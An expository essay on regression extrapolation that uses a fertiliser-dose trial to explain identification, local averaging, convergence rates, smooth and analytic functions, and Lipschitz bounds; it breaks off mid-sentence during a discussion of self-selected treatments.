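# Extrapolation beyond the data: why smoothness supports only local prediction and what global restrictions add

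## Predicting an average outcome where there are data

Regression analysis is the branch of statistics that predicts an outcome from the values of other variables, called predictors. It usually predicts an average, such as the average wage of people with twelve years of schooling. Extrapolation is prediction at a value of the predictor with no data at or near it. As Manski (1992) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, a researcher needs only minimal prior information about the population to predict where there are data, but a substantial amount to extrapolate.

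### A fertiliser trial

Suppose researchers fertilise a large number of fields, choosing each field's dose at random, and record how much more each field yields than it would have without fertiliser. They have tried doses throughout the ranges 0 to 4 units and 6 to 9 units, but no others. A farmer wants to know what gain to expect from a dose of 5, and from a dose of 12.

Let m(x) be the average gain among fields that get dose x. Suppose m(x) = 10x − x²/2 at the doses in the trial, so the average gain is 18 at dose 2, 32 at dose 4, 42 at dose 6 and 49.5 at dose 9. The researchers do not know this formula. They see the gains of individual fields, which vary around the average for each dose.

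The function m is the regression function. There is a good reason to aim for it in particular. If y is a field's gain and f is any rule for predicting y from the dose, then the average squared error of f splits into two parts:

E(f(x) − y)² = E(f(x) − m(x))² + E(m(x) − y)²

where E stands for the average over the population. The last term is the scatter of individual fields around the average for their dose, and no rule that looks only at the dose can reduce it. The other term vanishes when f equals m. So m is the best predictor, if squared error is the measure of "best". (Note that E averages over the doses that actually occur. A rule could give absurd answers at dose 12 and still get a perfect score.)

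The *support* of x is the set of values for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. In the trial it consists of the doses from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 9, end points included. Doses 5 and 12 are off the support, because no field ever gets a dose between 4 and 6 or above 9. Predictions at both doses therefore count as extrapolation here, although many people would call a prediction at dose 5 interpolation because there are data on both sides of it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) similarly reserves the word interpolation for regions where the data are dense enough.

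The farmer's question may go unanswered for two unrelated reasons. The trial may have too few fields, so that the averages depend heavily on which fields happened to be in it. This is sampling error, and adding fields reduces it. Or the question may remain unanswered however many fields are added. Manski separates the two problems by imagining a sample of unlimited size, which in the trial means knowing m exactly at every dose on the support. A quantity is *identified* if this knowledge, together with the researcher's assumptions, determines it. If it is not identified, a bigger trial of the same doses would not help, and the researcher needs different doses or further assumptions. Manski sees identification, far more than small samples, as the core problem of the social sciences.

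Identification can also be partial. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question identified when everything compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer to it, and partially identified when the compatible answers form a bounded or otherwise structured set. McCormick writes about hidden scientific mechanisms, but the definition also fits the farmer's question. If the evidence and assumptions allowed any average gain between 40 and 60 at dose 12, but none outside that range, m(12) would be partially identified.

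How much is identified therefore depends on what one assumes about m. A *local restriction* describes how m behaves very near each dose, without limiting how much m can change over a given distance. Continuity (m has no jumps) and differentiability (m has a definite slope at every dose) are both local restrictions. A *global restriction* links the values of m at distant doses. Linearity is the classic example. If m were a straight line, its values at two doses would determine its value at every other dose, including 12. With enough fields, the researchers in this trial could rule out a straight line, because the average gain visibly bends over the doses they tried.

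Comparisons between doses follow the same logic. Going from dose 4 to dose 6 raises the average gain by 42 − 32 = 10 units, and the trial identifies that difference even though nobody has tried the doses in between. The trial alone does not identify the difference between doses 9 and 12, because one of those doses is off the support.

### Averaging the fields nearby

Suppose first that the spreader has a setting for exactly 2 units, so that a positive share of the fields gets that dose. The researchers can then estimate m(2) by averaging the gains on those fields. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to m(2) as the trial grows. Manski points out that this requires only that m(2) exists and is finite. The function m need not be continuous, so a jump just above dose 2 would not affect the estimate.

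Now suppose that the spreader can deliver any amount at all. No field will get exactly 2 units, just as no one is exactly 180 centimetres tall to every decimal place, and the researchers have nothing to average. The obvious remedy is to use the fields with doses close to 2. Pick a distance h, called the *bandwidth*, and compute

(sum of the gains on fields whose dose is within h of 2) ÷ (number of such fields).

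This is a local average. *On the strong universal consistency of local averaging regression estimates* (Hansmann, Kohler and Walk, 2018) traces the sliding-window version above to papers by Nadaraya and by Watson in 1964. It traces an earlier version, which cuts the range of x into cells and averages within each, to John Tukey in 1947.

A local average at dose 2 needs some justification because it uses fields that did not get dose 2. Manski justifies it in two steps. The first keeps the bandwidth fixed at h = 1 as the trial grows. The local average then converges to the average gain among all fields with doses between 1 and 3. If the doses are evenly spread, that average is 17.83, while the true m(2) is 18. The difference comes from the bend in the curve, so adding more fields without changing the bandwidth will not remove it.

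The other step is to narrow the window. With h = 0.5 the average over the window is 17.96, and with h = 0.1 it is 17.998. Continuity guarantees that these averages approach m(2) as the window narrows. If m instead jumped from 18 at dose 2 to 25 immediately above it, every window around 2 would hold fields from both sides of the jump, and the average would approach 21.5 rather than 18. Continuity doesn't determine how narrow the window must be for the average to be within, say, 0.1 of m(2), but with an unlimited supply of fields this doesn't matter, because the researchers can keep narrowing it.

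The window cannot narrow arbitrarily fast, though. Suppose individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 around their average, and the trial has 7,000 fields spread evenly over the 7 units of dose in the support. A window with h = 1 holds about 2,000 fields, and the scatter leaves an error of roughly 0.22 in their average. With h = 0.1 there are 200 fields and the error is about 0.71. With h = 0.001 there are two fields and the error is about 7.

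As the trial grows, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how fast the window narrows compared with how fast the number of fields, n, increases. Under the rule h = 1/n, the window at dose 2 has width 2/n, and the expected number of fields in it is n × (2/n) ÷ 7 = 2/7. The window is therefore empty in about three trials out of four, whether each trial has a thousand fields or a million. Under the rule h = 1/√n, the window holds about 29 fields when n is 10,000 and about 286 when n is a million. With this second rule, the bias vanishes because h goes to zero, and the scatter averages out because the number of fields in the window keeps rising.

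With d predictors, the window is a d-dimensional ball whose volume is proportional to h^d, so the number of observations inside it grows like n·h^d. This number must go to infinity, so Manski's condition is that the bandwidth h must shrink to zero, but more slowly than n^(−1/d). The local average is then *consistent* (its error goes to zero as the sample grows) at every point of the support where m is continuous, provided the outcome has a finite variance. The researcher chooses the bandwidth, so only continuity and finite variance are claims about the world.

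Györfi's lecture notes, *Nonparametric Statistics* (2013), show how much a poor choice of bandwidth can increase the error at a realistic sample size. Györfi simulated 200 observations, with the predictor running from −1 to 1 and a true function pieced together from four polynomials, and estimated the function by a local average that gives closer points more weight. A bandwidth of 0.1 gave an average squared error of 0.0036. At 0.03 the error was 0.032, almost nine times as large, because each average rested on a handful of points. At 0.5 it was 0.013, because the window averaged over the features of the curve. These results come from one simulated data set, so the exact ratios mean little. The best bandwidth is awkward to find in practice because it depends on the scatter and on the steepness of the unknown function, and the researcher has to choose it from the data.

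The estimate did well even though Györfi's test function has a jump at −0.5, because predicting well on average doesn't require continuity. Manski's condition concerns a single point, whereas the squared error averaged over all the values of x that occur can go to zero even when the regression function is discontinuous. Charles Stone proved the first result of this kind in 1977, for an estimator that averages the k nearest observations instead of those within a fixed distance. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, proved it for windows. The error goes to zero for every joint distribution of x and y in which y² has a finite average, and estimators with this property are called "universally consistent". Roughly, this is because any regression function is close on average to some continuous one, so the places where local averaging goes wrong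 add little to the average error. Hansmann and colleagues later strengthened the result for a broad family of weighted windows, showing that the error goes to zero with probability one, not just on average over repeated samples.

"Universally" means only that the theorem holds for every distribution of the data. The error in the theorem is an average over the values of x that occur, so in the fertiliser trial, doses 5 and 12 have no weight in it.

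### What derivatives add

A consistent estimator's error goes to zero as the sample grows, but consistency doesn't determine how fast. Györfi notes that for any estimator there are distributions on which the error falls arbitrarily slowly. Getting a definite rate requires restricting the function being estimated, usually by assuming it has some number of derivatives.

At dose 4, the edge of the support, a window with h = 1 contains only fields with doses between 3 and 4. Their average gain is 28.8, well below the true value of 32, because the curve is rising and there are no fields above dose 4 to balance those below it. If m has a derivative, the researchers can instead fit a straight line to the same fields and use its value at dose 4. With many fields this gives 32.08, which reduces the bias from 3.2 to less than 0.1. If m has more derivatives, they can fit a parabola or a cubic and use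 a wider window for the same bias.

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, worked out exactly how much this helps. The function m has smoothness p if, near the point of interest, it stays within M·(distance)^p of a polynomial of degree less than p, for some fixed number M. For p = 2, the polynomial is the tangent line. The fertiliser curve has smoothness 2 with M = 1/2, because it differs from its tangent by exactly half the squared distance.

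The rate follows from balancing the two errors. A local polynomial with bandwidth h has a bias of order h^p. The window holds about n·h^d observations, so the scatter contributes an error of order 1/√(n·h^d). Narrowing the window lowers one and raises the other, and the total is smallest when they are of equal size, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2p+d)). Putting that back in gives an error of order

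n^(−p/(2p+d)).

Stone also proved that no other method can improve on this rate. The argument compares a function with a second one, made by adding a small smooth bump at the point of interest, with width n^(−1/(2p+d)) and height n^(−p/(2p+d)), times suitable constants. Both functions have smoothness p. About n^(2p/(2p+d)) observations fall on the bump, and the scatter in an average of that many is of the same order as the bump's height. These observations limit how tall the bump can be without being detected, and at this height the data cannot reliably distinguish the two functions. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by about half the bump's height for at least one of them, with a probability that does not go to zero as n grows.

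This result is about the error at a single point. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982), Stone showed that the same rate is the best possible for the typical error over a bounded region. The best possible rate for the largest error in the region is slightly slower, with (log n)/n in place of 1/n.

At this rate, halving the error takes 2^((2p+d)/p) = 4 × 2^(d/p) times as much data. The factor of 4 is what halving the error of any ordinary average requires. The additional factor of 2^(d/p) arises because the form of the function is unknown.

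| Number of predictors, d | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 128 | 23 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 23 |

With one predictor and p = 2, the researchers need about 5.7 times as many fields to halve the error at dose 2. If the average gain also depended on nine other predictors, such as rainfall, soil acidity and the slope of the land, they would need 128 times as many. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. It arises because dividing each of ten predictors into ten intervals creates ten billion cells to fill with data.

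Stone's theorem requires that the density of observations not fall to zero at the point of interest, which matters near the edge of a trial. If the density does fall to zero there, Stone judges that the rate probably cannot be achieved. So if only a few fields had received doses close to 9, the estimate of m(9) would improve more slowly than the table suggests, even though 9 is still on the support. A rate also gives no guarantee for a particular sample unless the value of a constant such as M is known.

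These theorems are old, and more data and faster computers have not changed the rate. Jirak, Meister and Rohde (2026), in *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression*, restate it (for squared error, so with twice the exponent) and note that, because it is the best possible, the only way to improve on it is to impose stronger conditions on the function. The usual condition is additivity, which means that m is a sum of separate curves, one for each predictor. Each curve can then be estimated at the one-predictor rate, so under p = 2 the factor of 128 drops back to 5.7. But additivity is already a global restriction, because it links values of m at points that may be far apart. For example, it requires that going from dose 2 to dose 3 add the same average gain on the driest field as on the wettest.

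Several predictors also make it easier to leave the support without noticing, because each value can appear in the data even when their combination does not. If, contrary to the trial described above, every wet field had received a dose below 4 and every dry field a dose above 6, the data would contain dry fields and fields with dose 2, but no dry field with dose 2. Manski treats the extreme case, in which one predictor is an exact function of another. Varying one while holding the other fixed then always means leaving the support, so their separate contributions are identified only under a global restriction.

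### The same estimator at dose 12

On the support, more data would reduce all these difficulties. Needing 128 times as much data is discouraging, but someone who collected it would get the benefit. We can now apply the local average to the farmer's question about dose 12.

With a bandwidth of 4, the window runs from 8 to 16 and contains only the fields with doses between 8 and 9, whose average gain is about 48.8. With a bandwidth of 3.5, it contains the fields between 8.5 and 9, and the average is about 49.2. At 3.1, only the fields above 8.9 are left, and the average is about 49.4. Narrowing the bandwidth brought the estimate ever closer to its target at dose 2, but at dose 12 it only moves the average towards the gain at dose 9. Once the bandwidth falls below 3, the window contains no fields, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and, as Manski says, the estimate ceases to exist. The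 same happens at dose 5 once the bandwidth falls below 1.

Other estimators do return a number. Hansmann and colleagues, like Györfi, treat zero divided by zero as zero when a window is empty. This is harmless on the support, where empty windows become rare as the sample grows, but at dose 12 it predicts a gain of zero. An average over the k nearest fields always has fields to use. Györfi proves that the nearest neighbours converge to any point of the support, as long as k's share of the sample shrinks to zero. But no field ever comes within 3 units of dose 12, so the doses of its nearest neighbours approach 9 and the estimate converges to 49.5. A straight line fitted to the same neighbours estimates the curve's slope at dose 9, which is 1, and extending the line to dose 12 gives 52.5.

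With enough fields, these three procedures would agree as closely as we like at every dose from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 9. At dose 12, however, their predictions would converge to 0, 49.5 and 52.5. A larger trial would not help us choose among these values, because every new field would get a dose of 9 or less. Engelke and colleagues describe the same behaviour in flexible machine-learning methods such as neural networks, which predict well where data are dense but arbitrarily where information is missing.

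## Why smoothness alone says nothing where there are no data

The three procedures gave 0, 49.5 and 52.5 at dose 12, and a short argument by Manski shows that no procedure, however clever, can determine the right answer from the data alone. Random sampling reveals, at best, the joint distribution of dose and gain, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. No field receives dose 12, so what fields would gain at that dose has no effect on the distribution. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalising this kind of reasoning in 1949.

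Two regions running the same trial could have the same distribution of yield gains at every dose up to 9 but differ at a dose of 12. In one region, that dose would raise yields by 48 on average. In the other, it would scorch the roots and lower yields by 30. Any data set from doses up to 9 is equally likely to come from either region. A prediction procedure turns a data set into a number, so given the same data it must return the same number for both regions. Since the true averages at 12 are 78 apart, that number is wrong by at least 39 in one of them. The choice of −30 was arbitrary, and a low enough figure would make the error as large as we like.

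Choosing the procedure that fits best does not solve this problem, because the measure of fit does not include doses 5 and 12. Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, conclude that the shape of the candidate curves where there are no data is arbitrary unless the researcher restricts it. Their example is a proposed tax that would push a price outside its recorded range. Cross-validation has the same limitation. It scores each curve on a randomly chosen part of the sample that was not used in the fit, but the fields in that part also got doses of 9 or less.

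### What the average means at an untried dose

The argument about the two regions assumed that there is such a thing as the average gain at dose 12. The data do not define one. In probability theory, the regression function m is any function that gives the right total over every range of doses:

E(m(x)·1[x in A]) = E(y·1[x in A]) for every set of doses A,

where 1[x in A] equals one if the dose is in A and zero otherwise. If A contains only doses above 9, both sides are zero whatever m is. A function with m(12) = 48 satisfies the definition, and so does one with m(12) = 1,000,000.

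If the spreader can deliver any amount, each single dose has probability zero, so the definition alone also does not determine m(2). Continuity determines it, because two continuous functions that differed at dose 2 would also differ at all doses close to 2. Those doses together have positive probability, so at least one of the functions would give a wrong total. This argument does not apply at dose 12, because the doses close to 12 have probability zero even when taken together.

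Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, therefore start from a Markov kernel, a rule Q that assigns a distribution of gains to every possible dose, including doses that nobody uses. In their model, something selects a dose x, and then the gain is a random draw from Q(x). The regression function m(x) is the mean of Q(x), so m(12) is now defined, although the data still don't determine it.

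Pfister and Bühlmann warn that the two steps need not match any real mechanism. Alternatively, a causal model defines m(12) as the average gain if someone set the dose to 12. This reading suits the fertiliser trial, where the researchers chose the doses and could have chosen 12. It is harder to say what the average wage of people with forty years of schooling would be, since that depends on who those people are and why they studied for so long, and the question has no answer without a model of how wages arise.

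Interpreting m(12) causally does not determine its value. Pfister and Bühlmann note that, without further assumptions, the usual causal arguments identify a dose-response curve only at doses that occur. Assigning doses at random ensures that the difference in response between doses 2 and 8 is due to the fertiliser, but it provides no information about the response at dose 12.

### How near is near?

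Suppose m is defined at every dose and is continuous. The closest dose to 12 on the support is 9, where the average gain is 49.5. Continuity implies that m(x) is near m(9) when x is near 9. As Manski observes, it does not define "near" numerically in either case, so we cannot tell from continuity alone whether the 3 units between doses 9 and 12 are a small distance or a large one.

The formal definition makes this easier to see. The function m is continuous at dose 9 if

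for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |m(x) − m(9)| < ε whenever |x − 9| < δ.

Continuity means that for each tolerance ε, there is a suitable distance δ, but δ may depend on both ε and the function m, which the researchers are trying to learn. For a tolerance of 1, the trial shows that any distance up to 0.73 works below dose 9, because the average gain first comes within 1 of 49.5 at a dose of about 8.27. Above dose 9, where there are no data, δ could be 2, 0.2 or a millionth, and m would be continuous in each case.

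The farmer instead starts from the distance, which is fixed at 3, and needs to know how much m could change over it. Continuity does not limit that change. Uniform continuity, which requires one δ to work at every dose, does not limit it either, because every continuous function on the closed range from 0 to 12 is uniformly continuous and δ still depends on the unknown function. A single δ that worked for every function under consideration would be informative. A stated limit on how steep m can be provides such a δ, but that limit is a global restriction.

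At dose 2, not knowing the size of δ does not matter, because the shrinking window eventually becomes narrower than any δ. This is also why Manski can say that any sensible measure of distance will work on the support.

Dose 5 is only 1 unit from the data, but the two closest doses, 4 and 6, have average gains of 32 and 42, so m(5) can't be within 1 of both averages. Continuity implies that m takes every value between 32 and 42 somewhere between doses 4 and 6. If m is also differentiable, its slope must equal (42 − 32) ÷ 2 = 5 at some dose in the gap. But we can't tell from either fact which doses these are, so neither constrains m(5).

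*the limits of knowledge in economics 23* (2014), a blog post by a former student of Manski, describes graphs from one of Manski's books with the same gap between 4 and 6. According to the post, most analysts would draw some line across the gap and read off the value at 5. In the fertiliser trial, a straight line would give 37, close to the true 37.5. But the post warns that a value may be missing from the data because outcomes there are unstable. The researchers created the gap in the trial themselves, but in records of what farmers do, a dose might be missing because crops fail at it.

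With more than one predictor, which data point is closest can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose again that wet fields got only doses up to 4 and dry fields only doses from 6 up, where "wet" means at least 800 millimetres of rain and "dry" means at most 400. A farmer whose field gets 400 millimetres asks about dose 2. The closest point could be a field with the same rainfall that got dose 6, or a field with 800 millimetres of rain that got dose 2. If we measure rain in millimetres, the distances are 4 and 400, so the dry field is closer. If we measure it in metres, they are 4 and 0.4, so the wet field is closer. The two fields may have very different average gains.

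Pfister and Bühlmann also caution against using distance to the data to judge how risky a prediction is, especially with several predictors. Distance is computed from the predictors alone, so it doesn't account for how m depends on them. If the outcome doesn't depend on rainfall, a field with rainfall far outside the data poses no problem, but if it depends heavily on rainfall, even a small step beyond the data may matter a great deal.

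McCormick adds that with very many predictors, the closest and farthest observations can be almost equally far away. If 1,000 predictors vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the distance between two random cases averages about 12.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. When predictors are correlated, as they usually are in real data, the data occupy a thin region of the possible combinations, and most combinations are off the support. McCormick shows that if the data lie in a set with fewer dimensions than there are predictors, they cannot determine a function from a rich class outside that set without additional constraints.

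### Any number of derivatives

Perhaps continuity is simply too weak, and a really smooth function would have less freedom. The fertiliser curve has slope 1 at dose 9. If m is differentiable there, then

m(x) = 49.5 + (x − 9) + remainder,

where the remainder becomes negligible compared with x − 9 as x approaches 9. This again is a statement about a limit. At dose 12 the line gives 52.5 and the true value is 48, so the remainder is −4.5, and differentiability would have allowed any other number.

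Economists run into a similar difficulty with regression discontinuity designs, which estimate the effect of a scholarship, for example, by comparing students just above and just below the qualifying mark. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) proposes reporting both the effect at the mark and how fast it changes there, but acknowledges that this rate of change can be difficult to interpret, particularly when it isn't zero.

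Second, third and higher derivatives do not help either, and an explicit example proves it. Define

b(x) = e·exp(−1/(1 − (x − 5)²)) for doses between 4 and 6, and b(x) = 0 at all other doses.

At dose 5 the exponent is −1, so b(5) = e·e⁻¹ = 1. For any number c, the function m + c·b equals m at every dose in the trial, and its value at dose 5 is 37.5 + c.

We still need to check that b joins smoothly at doses 4 and 6. The quantity t = 1 − (x − 5)² falls to zero as x approaches either dose from inside the gap. Inside the gap, every derivative of b is exp(−1/t) multiplied by powers of 1/t and a polynomial in x. As t shrinks, exp(−1/t) shrinks faster than any power of 1/t grows, so every derivative approaches zero at the edges of the gap, matching the derivatives of the zero function on the other side. So b has infinitely many derivatives everywhere, and m + c·b has as many as m.

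The table gives average gains under the true curve and two alternatives.

| Dose | True curve | c = 12.5 | c = −37.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 4.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| 4.5 | 34.9 | 43.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 5.5 | 39.9 | 48.8 | 13.0 |
| 5.9 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| 6 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

For dose 12, we can use a similar function, g(x) = exp(1/3)·exp(−1/(x − 9)) for doses above 9 and zero for doses up to 9. Then g(12) = exp(1/3 − 1/3) = 1, so adding c·g to m changes m(12) from 48 to 48 + c without altering anything the trial could measure. The same check shows that g is infinitely differentiable, with every derivative zero at dose 9. Adding c·g therefore leaves every derivative of m at dose 9 unchanged, so knowing all of them exactly, not just the slope, would still leave m(12) completely open.

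Since c can be any number, m(5) and m(12) are not even partially identified. Knowledge of the outcome y could still limit them. If no field can gain more than 200 units or lose more than 50, then neither can the average at any dose. But that limit comes from the possible values of y and would hold even if m were full of jumps.

Many people will find the last column of the table absurd, and they may well be right about fertiliser. Even the milder alternative, with c = 12.5, requires the average gain to rise at about 33 per unit of dose near dose 4.2, while the steepest slope in the trial is 10, at dose 0. Anyone who rejects the alternative for this reason is assuming a limit on steepness somewhere between 10 and 33, which may be sensible but doesn't follow from infinite differentiability.

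### The exception: analytic functions

One kind of smoothness, analyticity, does determine m off the support. A function is *analytic* if, near each point, it equals its power series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. The function b is not analytic, because its power series at dose 4 doesn't match it nearby. All its derivatives at 4 are zero, so the series is zero, but b is positive immediately above 4.

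If two analytic functions agree on some interval, however short, they agree everywhere. Suppose they agreed from dose 0 up to some last dose and differed after it. All their derivatives would match at that dose, so they would have the same power series there. They would then agree a little beyond it, so it couldn't be the last. If the researchers assumed that m is analytic at all doses and knew it exactly between 0 and 4, they could conclude that m(5) = 37.5 and m(12) = 48 without using the fields with doses above 6.

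In the terms used here, analyticity is a global restriction, even though its definition refers only to what happens near each point, because it ties the values of m at distant doses to one another as rigidly as linearity does. It is also a strong assumption about a crop, because m would not be analytic if extra fertiliser had no effect at all beyond some dose, however gently the curve levelled off.

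The conclusion also depends on knowing m exactly, which no finite trial can achieve. When individual gains have a standard deviation of 10, averaging a million fields at one dose still leaves an error of about 0.01. If the researchers also filled the gap and knew m to within 0.01 at every dose from 0 to 9, how far off could they be at dose 12?

Chebyshev polynomials provide the worst cases. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n, Tₙ, oscillates between −1 and 1 as its argument runs from −1 to 1. Beyond that range it grows faster than any other polynomial of the same degree that stays within those limits. To use it here, rescale the doses with z = (x − 4.5)/4.5, so that doses 0 to 9 become −1 to 1 and dose 12 becomes 5/3. For z above 1,

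Tₙ(z) = ½·[(z + √(z² − 1))ⁿ + (z + √(z² − 1))⁻ⁿ].

At z = 5/3 the square root is 4/3, so the term in round brackets is 3 and Tₙ is about 3ⁿ/2. For n = 10 that is roughly 29,500. An error of 0.01·T₁₀ never exceeds 0.01 at any dose from 0 to 9 but reaches about 295 at dose 12. With n = 20 the error at dose 12 is about 17 million. The function m remains analytic when such a polynomial is added to it, so assuming analyticity does not rule out these errors.

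The prediction at dose 5 is less vulnerable but still unreliable. The actual trial has no data between doses 4 and 6, so a polynomial of degree 40 can stay within 0.01 of zero at all the observed doses and still reach 16.6 at dose 5. With degree 50, it can reach 126.

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves the general result for analytic functions in the complex plane. Exact values on a suitable connected set determine the function, but values with any error, however small, imply "no bounds whatsoever" on it elsewhere. So if m is analytic, m(12) is identified, meaning that a sample of unlimited size would determine it, but no finite sample limits how wrong an estimate could be.

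### What a bound on the function restores

Extrapolation becomes stable again if one also assumes that the function's size stays below a stated bound. *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) works out how much can be recovered. It treats x as a complex number and assumes that, inside an ellipse around the observed range, the function is analytic and never larger than Q in absolute value. In the rescaled units, the ellipse has its foci at −1 and 1, and ρ, the sum of its two semi-axes, measures its size. On the real line, the ellipse extends to (ρ + 1/ρ)/2.

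With ρ = 9, the ellipse extends to dose 25, and Q = 400 is large enough for the fertiliser curve. The researchers' method fits a polynomial of limited degree M by least squares, which leaves two sources of error at dose 12. Omitting the higher-degree terms adds an error of about 400/3ᴹ, and the error of 0.01 in the data grows to about 0.01·3ᴹ. Raising M therefore reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal, at about 2 each, when M is 4.8. Constants and logarithmic factors aside, the researchers could predict m(12) to within a few units, whereas analyticity alone guaranteed no accuracy there.

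In general, if the data have error ε, the error of the prediction is of order

Q·(ε/Q)^α, with α = 1 − log(z + √(z² − 1))/log ρ.

The exponent α is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 where the ellipse ends. At dose 12 with ρ = 9, it is 1/2. If the researchers assume the same bound only on a smaller ellipse that ends at dose 13, α drops to about 0.12 and the error rises from about 2 to more than 100. The prediction's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how far beyond the data they assume the bound holds.

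Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method can do substantially better. They construct a function that stays within ε of zero on the observed range and grows about as fast as the assumptions allow beyond it. Like Stone's bump, this function cannot be distinguished from zero using the data, so any method must be wrong by at least half the function's height, either for it or for the zero function.

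It is hard to see what evidence could support a particular Q, because the bound must hold at complex doses, which have no agronomic meaning. But complex values can't be ignored, as Demanet and Townsend illustrate with the function 1/(1 + x²). On the real line it is smooth everywhere and never exceeds 1, but it becomes infinite at x = √−1. Their guarantee for this function, from data between −1 and 1, therefore ends at x = √2, even when the data contain no error.

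How far a function can be extrapolated depends on the shape of the region where it is bounded as much as on the region's size. Trefethen considers a function that is bounded only inside a half-strip of the complex plane, with data along its short end. Moving away from the data by about three times the strip's width divides the number of correct digits by roughly 15,000, so 3 correct digits there would require 45,000 at the start. Weierstrass's classical method of computing the continuation follows the proof that analytic functions agree everywhere if they agree near one point. It extends the function a little by its power series, then starts again from the new point. Over the same distance, this method divides the number of correct digits by about 26 million.

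Once there is a bound, more fields improve the prediction, but slowly. Demanet and Townsend show that the prediction converges to the truth if the errors in the data are independent and normally distributed and the number of observations grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. They call this growth requirement "quite prohibitive". Balancing the terms in their formula gives an error that shrinks like n^(−α/2). Reducing the error at dose 12 tenfold takes 10,000 times as many fields if the ellipse ends at dose 25, and more than 10¹⁶ times as many if it ends at dose 13.

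## Bounds from a numerical limit on how fast the function changes

Unlike Demanet and Townsend's bound, a limit on how much the average gain can change per unit of fertiliser concerns only real doses, and an agronomist may well have an opinion about it. The simplest version states a number L and requires that

|m(x) − m(s)| ≤ L·|x − s| for every pair of doses x and s.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant L. Wherever m has a slope, that slope is between −L and L. Unlike continuity alone, the Lipschitz condition limits how much m can change between doses 9 and 12. If L = 10, m(12) is within 30 of m(9), because the doses are 3 units apart.

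### Deriving the bounds

Suppose L = 10 and the farmer asks about dose 5. The average gain at dose 4 is 32, so m(5) must be between 22 and 42. The average gain at dose 6 is 42, so m(5) must also be between 32 and 52. Only values from 32 to 42 satisfy both. The intervals from the other doses in the trial don't narrow this range. For example, dose 2 only limits m(5) to between −12 and 48.

In general, m(x) is at least the largest value of m(s) − L|x − s| and at most the smallest value of m(s) + L|x − s| over all observed doses s. At dose 12, the closest observed dose gives both bounds, so m(12) is between 49.5 − 30 = 19.5 and 49.5 + 30 = 79.5.

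McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Whitney (1934), in *Analytic extensions of differentiable functions defined in closed sets*, arrived at these formulas independently. Petrakis (2018), in *McShane-Whitney Extensions in Constructive Analysis*, sets out the reasoning in a few lines. If the observed gains respect the limit, then for any two observed doses s and s′,

m(s) − m(s′) ≤ L|s − s′| ≤ L|s − x| + L|x − s′|.

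Rearranging gives m(s) − L|x − s| ≤ m(s′) + L|x − s′|. So no lower limit exceeds an upper limit, and at least one value of m(x) is always possible.

The bounds are also *sharp*, meaning that only a further assumption could narrow them. Let U(x) be the upper bound at each dose x. Moving x by some amount changes each distance |x − s| by at most that amount, so U changes by at most L times as much. U also equals m at every observed dose. It is therefore a possible regression function, and so is the lower bound. Any weighted average of the two also satisfies the limit, so every value between the bounds is possible.

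This argument relies only on the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so it works with several predictors and any measure of distance. It also removes the earlier difficulty with units. The farmer with 400 millimetres of rain asked about dose 2, and the closest fields were a dry one at dose 6 and a wet one, with 800 millimetres, at dose 2. If the average gain changes by at most 10 per unit of dose and at most 0.05 per millimetre of rain, the average gain for the farmer is within 40 of the dry field's average and within 20 of the wet field's. Measuring rain in metres changes 0.05 to 50 but leaves both bounds the same. However, the researchers now have to justify two limits, one for dose and one for rain.

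### What the trial can say about L

The trial rules out every value of L below 10. The average gain rises by 9.5 between doses 0 and 1, so L must be at least 9.5. Over shorter steps from dose 0, the rise per unit of dose gets as close to 10 as we like, which rules out the remaining values below 10.

The trial cannot rule out any limit L of 10 or above, because for each one the McShane–Whitney formulas produce a function that fits the data perfectly and respects the limit. With L = 20, the bounds are [22, 52] at dose 5 and [−10.5, 109.5] at dose 12. For any L of 10 or above, the width is 6L at dose 12 and 2L − 10 at dose 5. The 10 is subtracted because the known rise of 10 between doses 4 and 6 accounts for some of the change that L permits.

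Choosing L = 10 means assuming that m is nowhere steeper than at its steepest point in the trial. For a crop with diminishing returns, that's reasonable while yields are rising, since the first units of fertiliser do the most good. It's less obviously reasonable once yields start to fall, because a dose that scorches the roots could reduce them very quickly.

Some questions don't need a precise L. If the farmer only wants to know whether dose 12 is better than no fertiliser, the answer is yes for any L below 16.5, the value at which the lower bound reaches zero.

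### When people choose their own dose

The results so far assume that researchers assigned the doses at random. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The identification power of smoothness assumptions in models with counterfactual outcomes*, apply the same kind of limit when people choose their own treatment, such as how long to stay at school. The data show what people with twelve years of schooling earn on average, but not what the same people would have earned with sixteen. Those who did stay for sixteen may have been more able to begin with.

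So for each group the researcher knows the average outcome at only one treatment, the one its members chose. Kim and colleagues assume that within every group the average outcome would change by at most b per unit of treatment. If a group chose s, its average outcome under treatment t is then within b|t − s| of the average observed for it. Averaging over the groups puts the population's average outcome under t between

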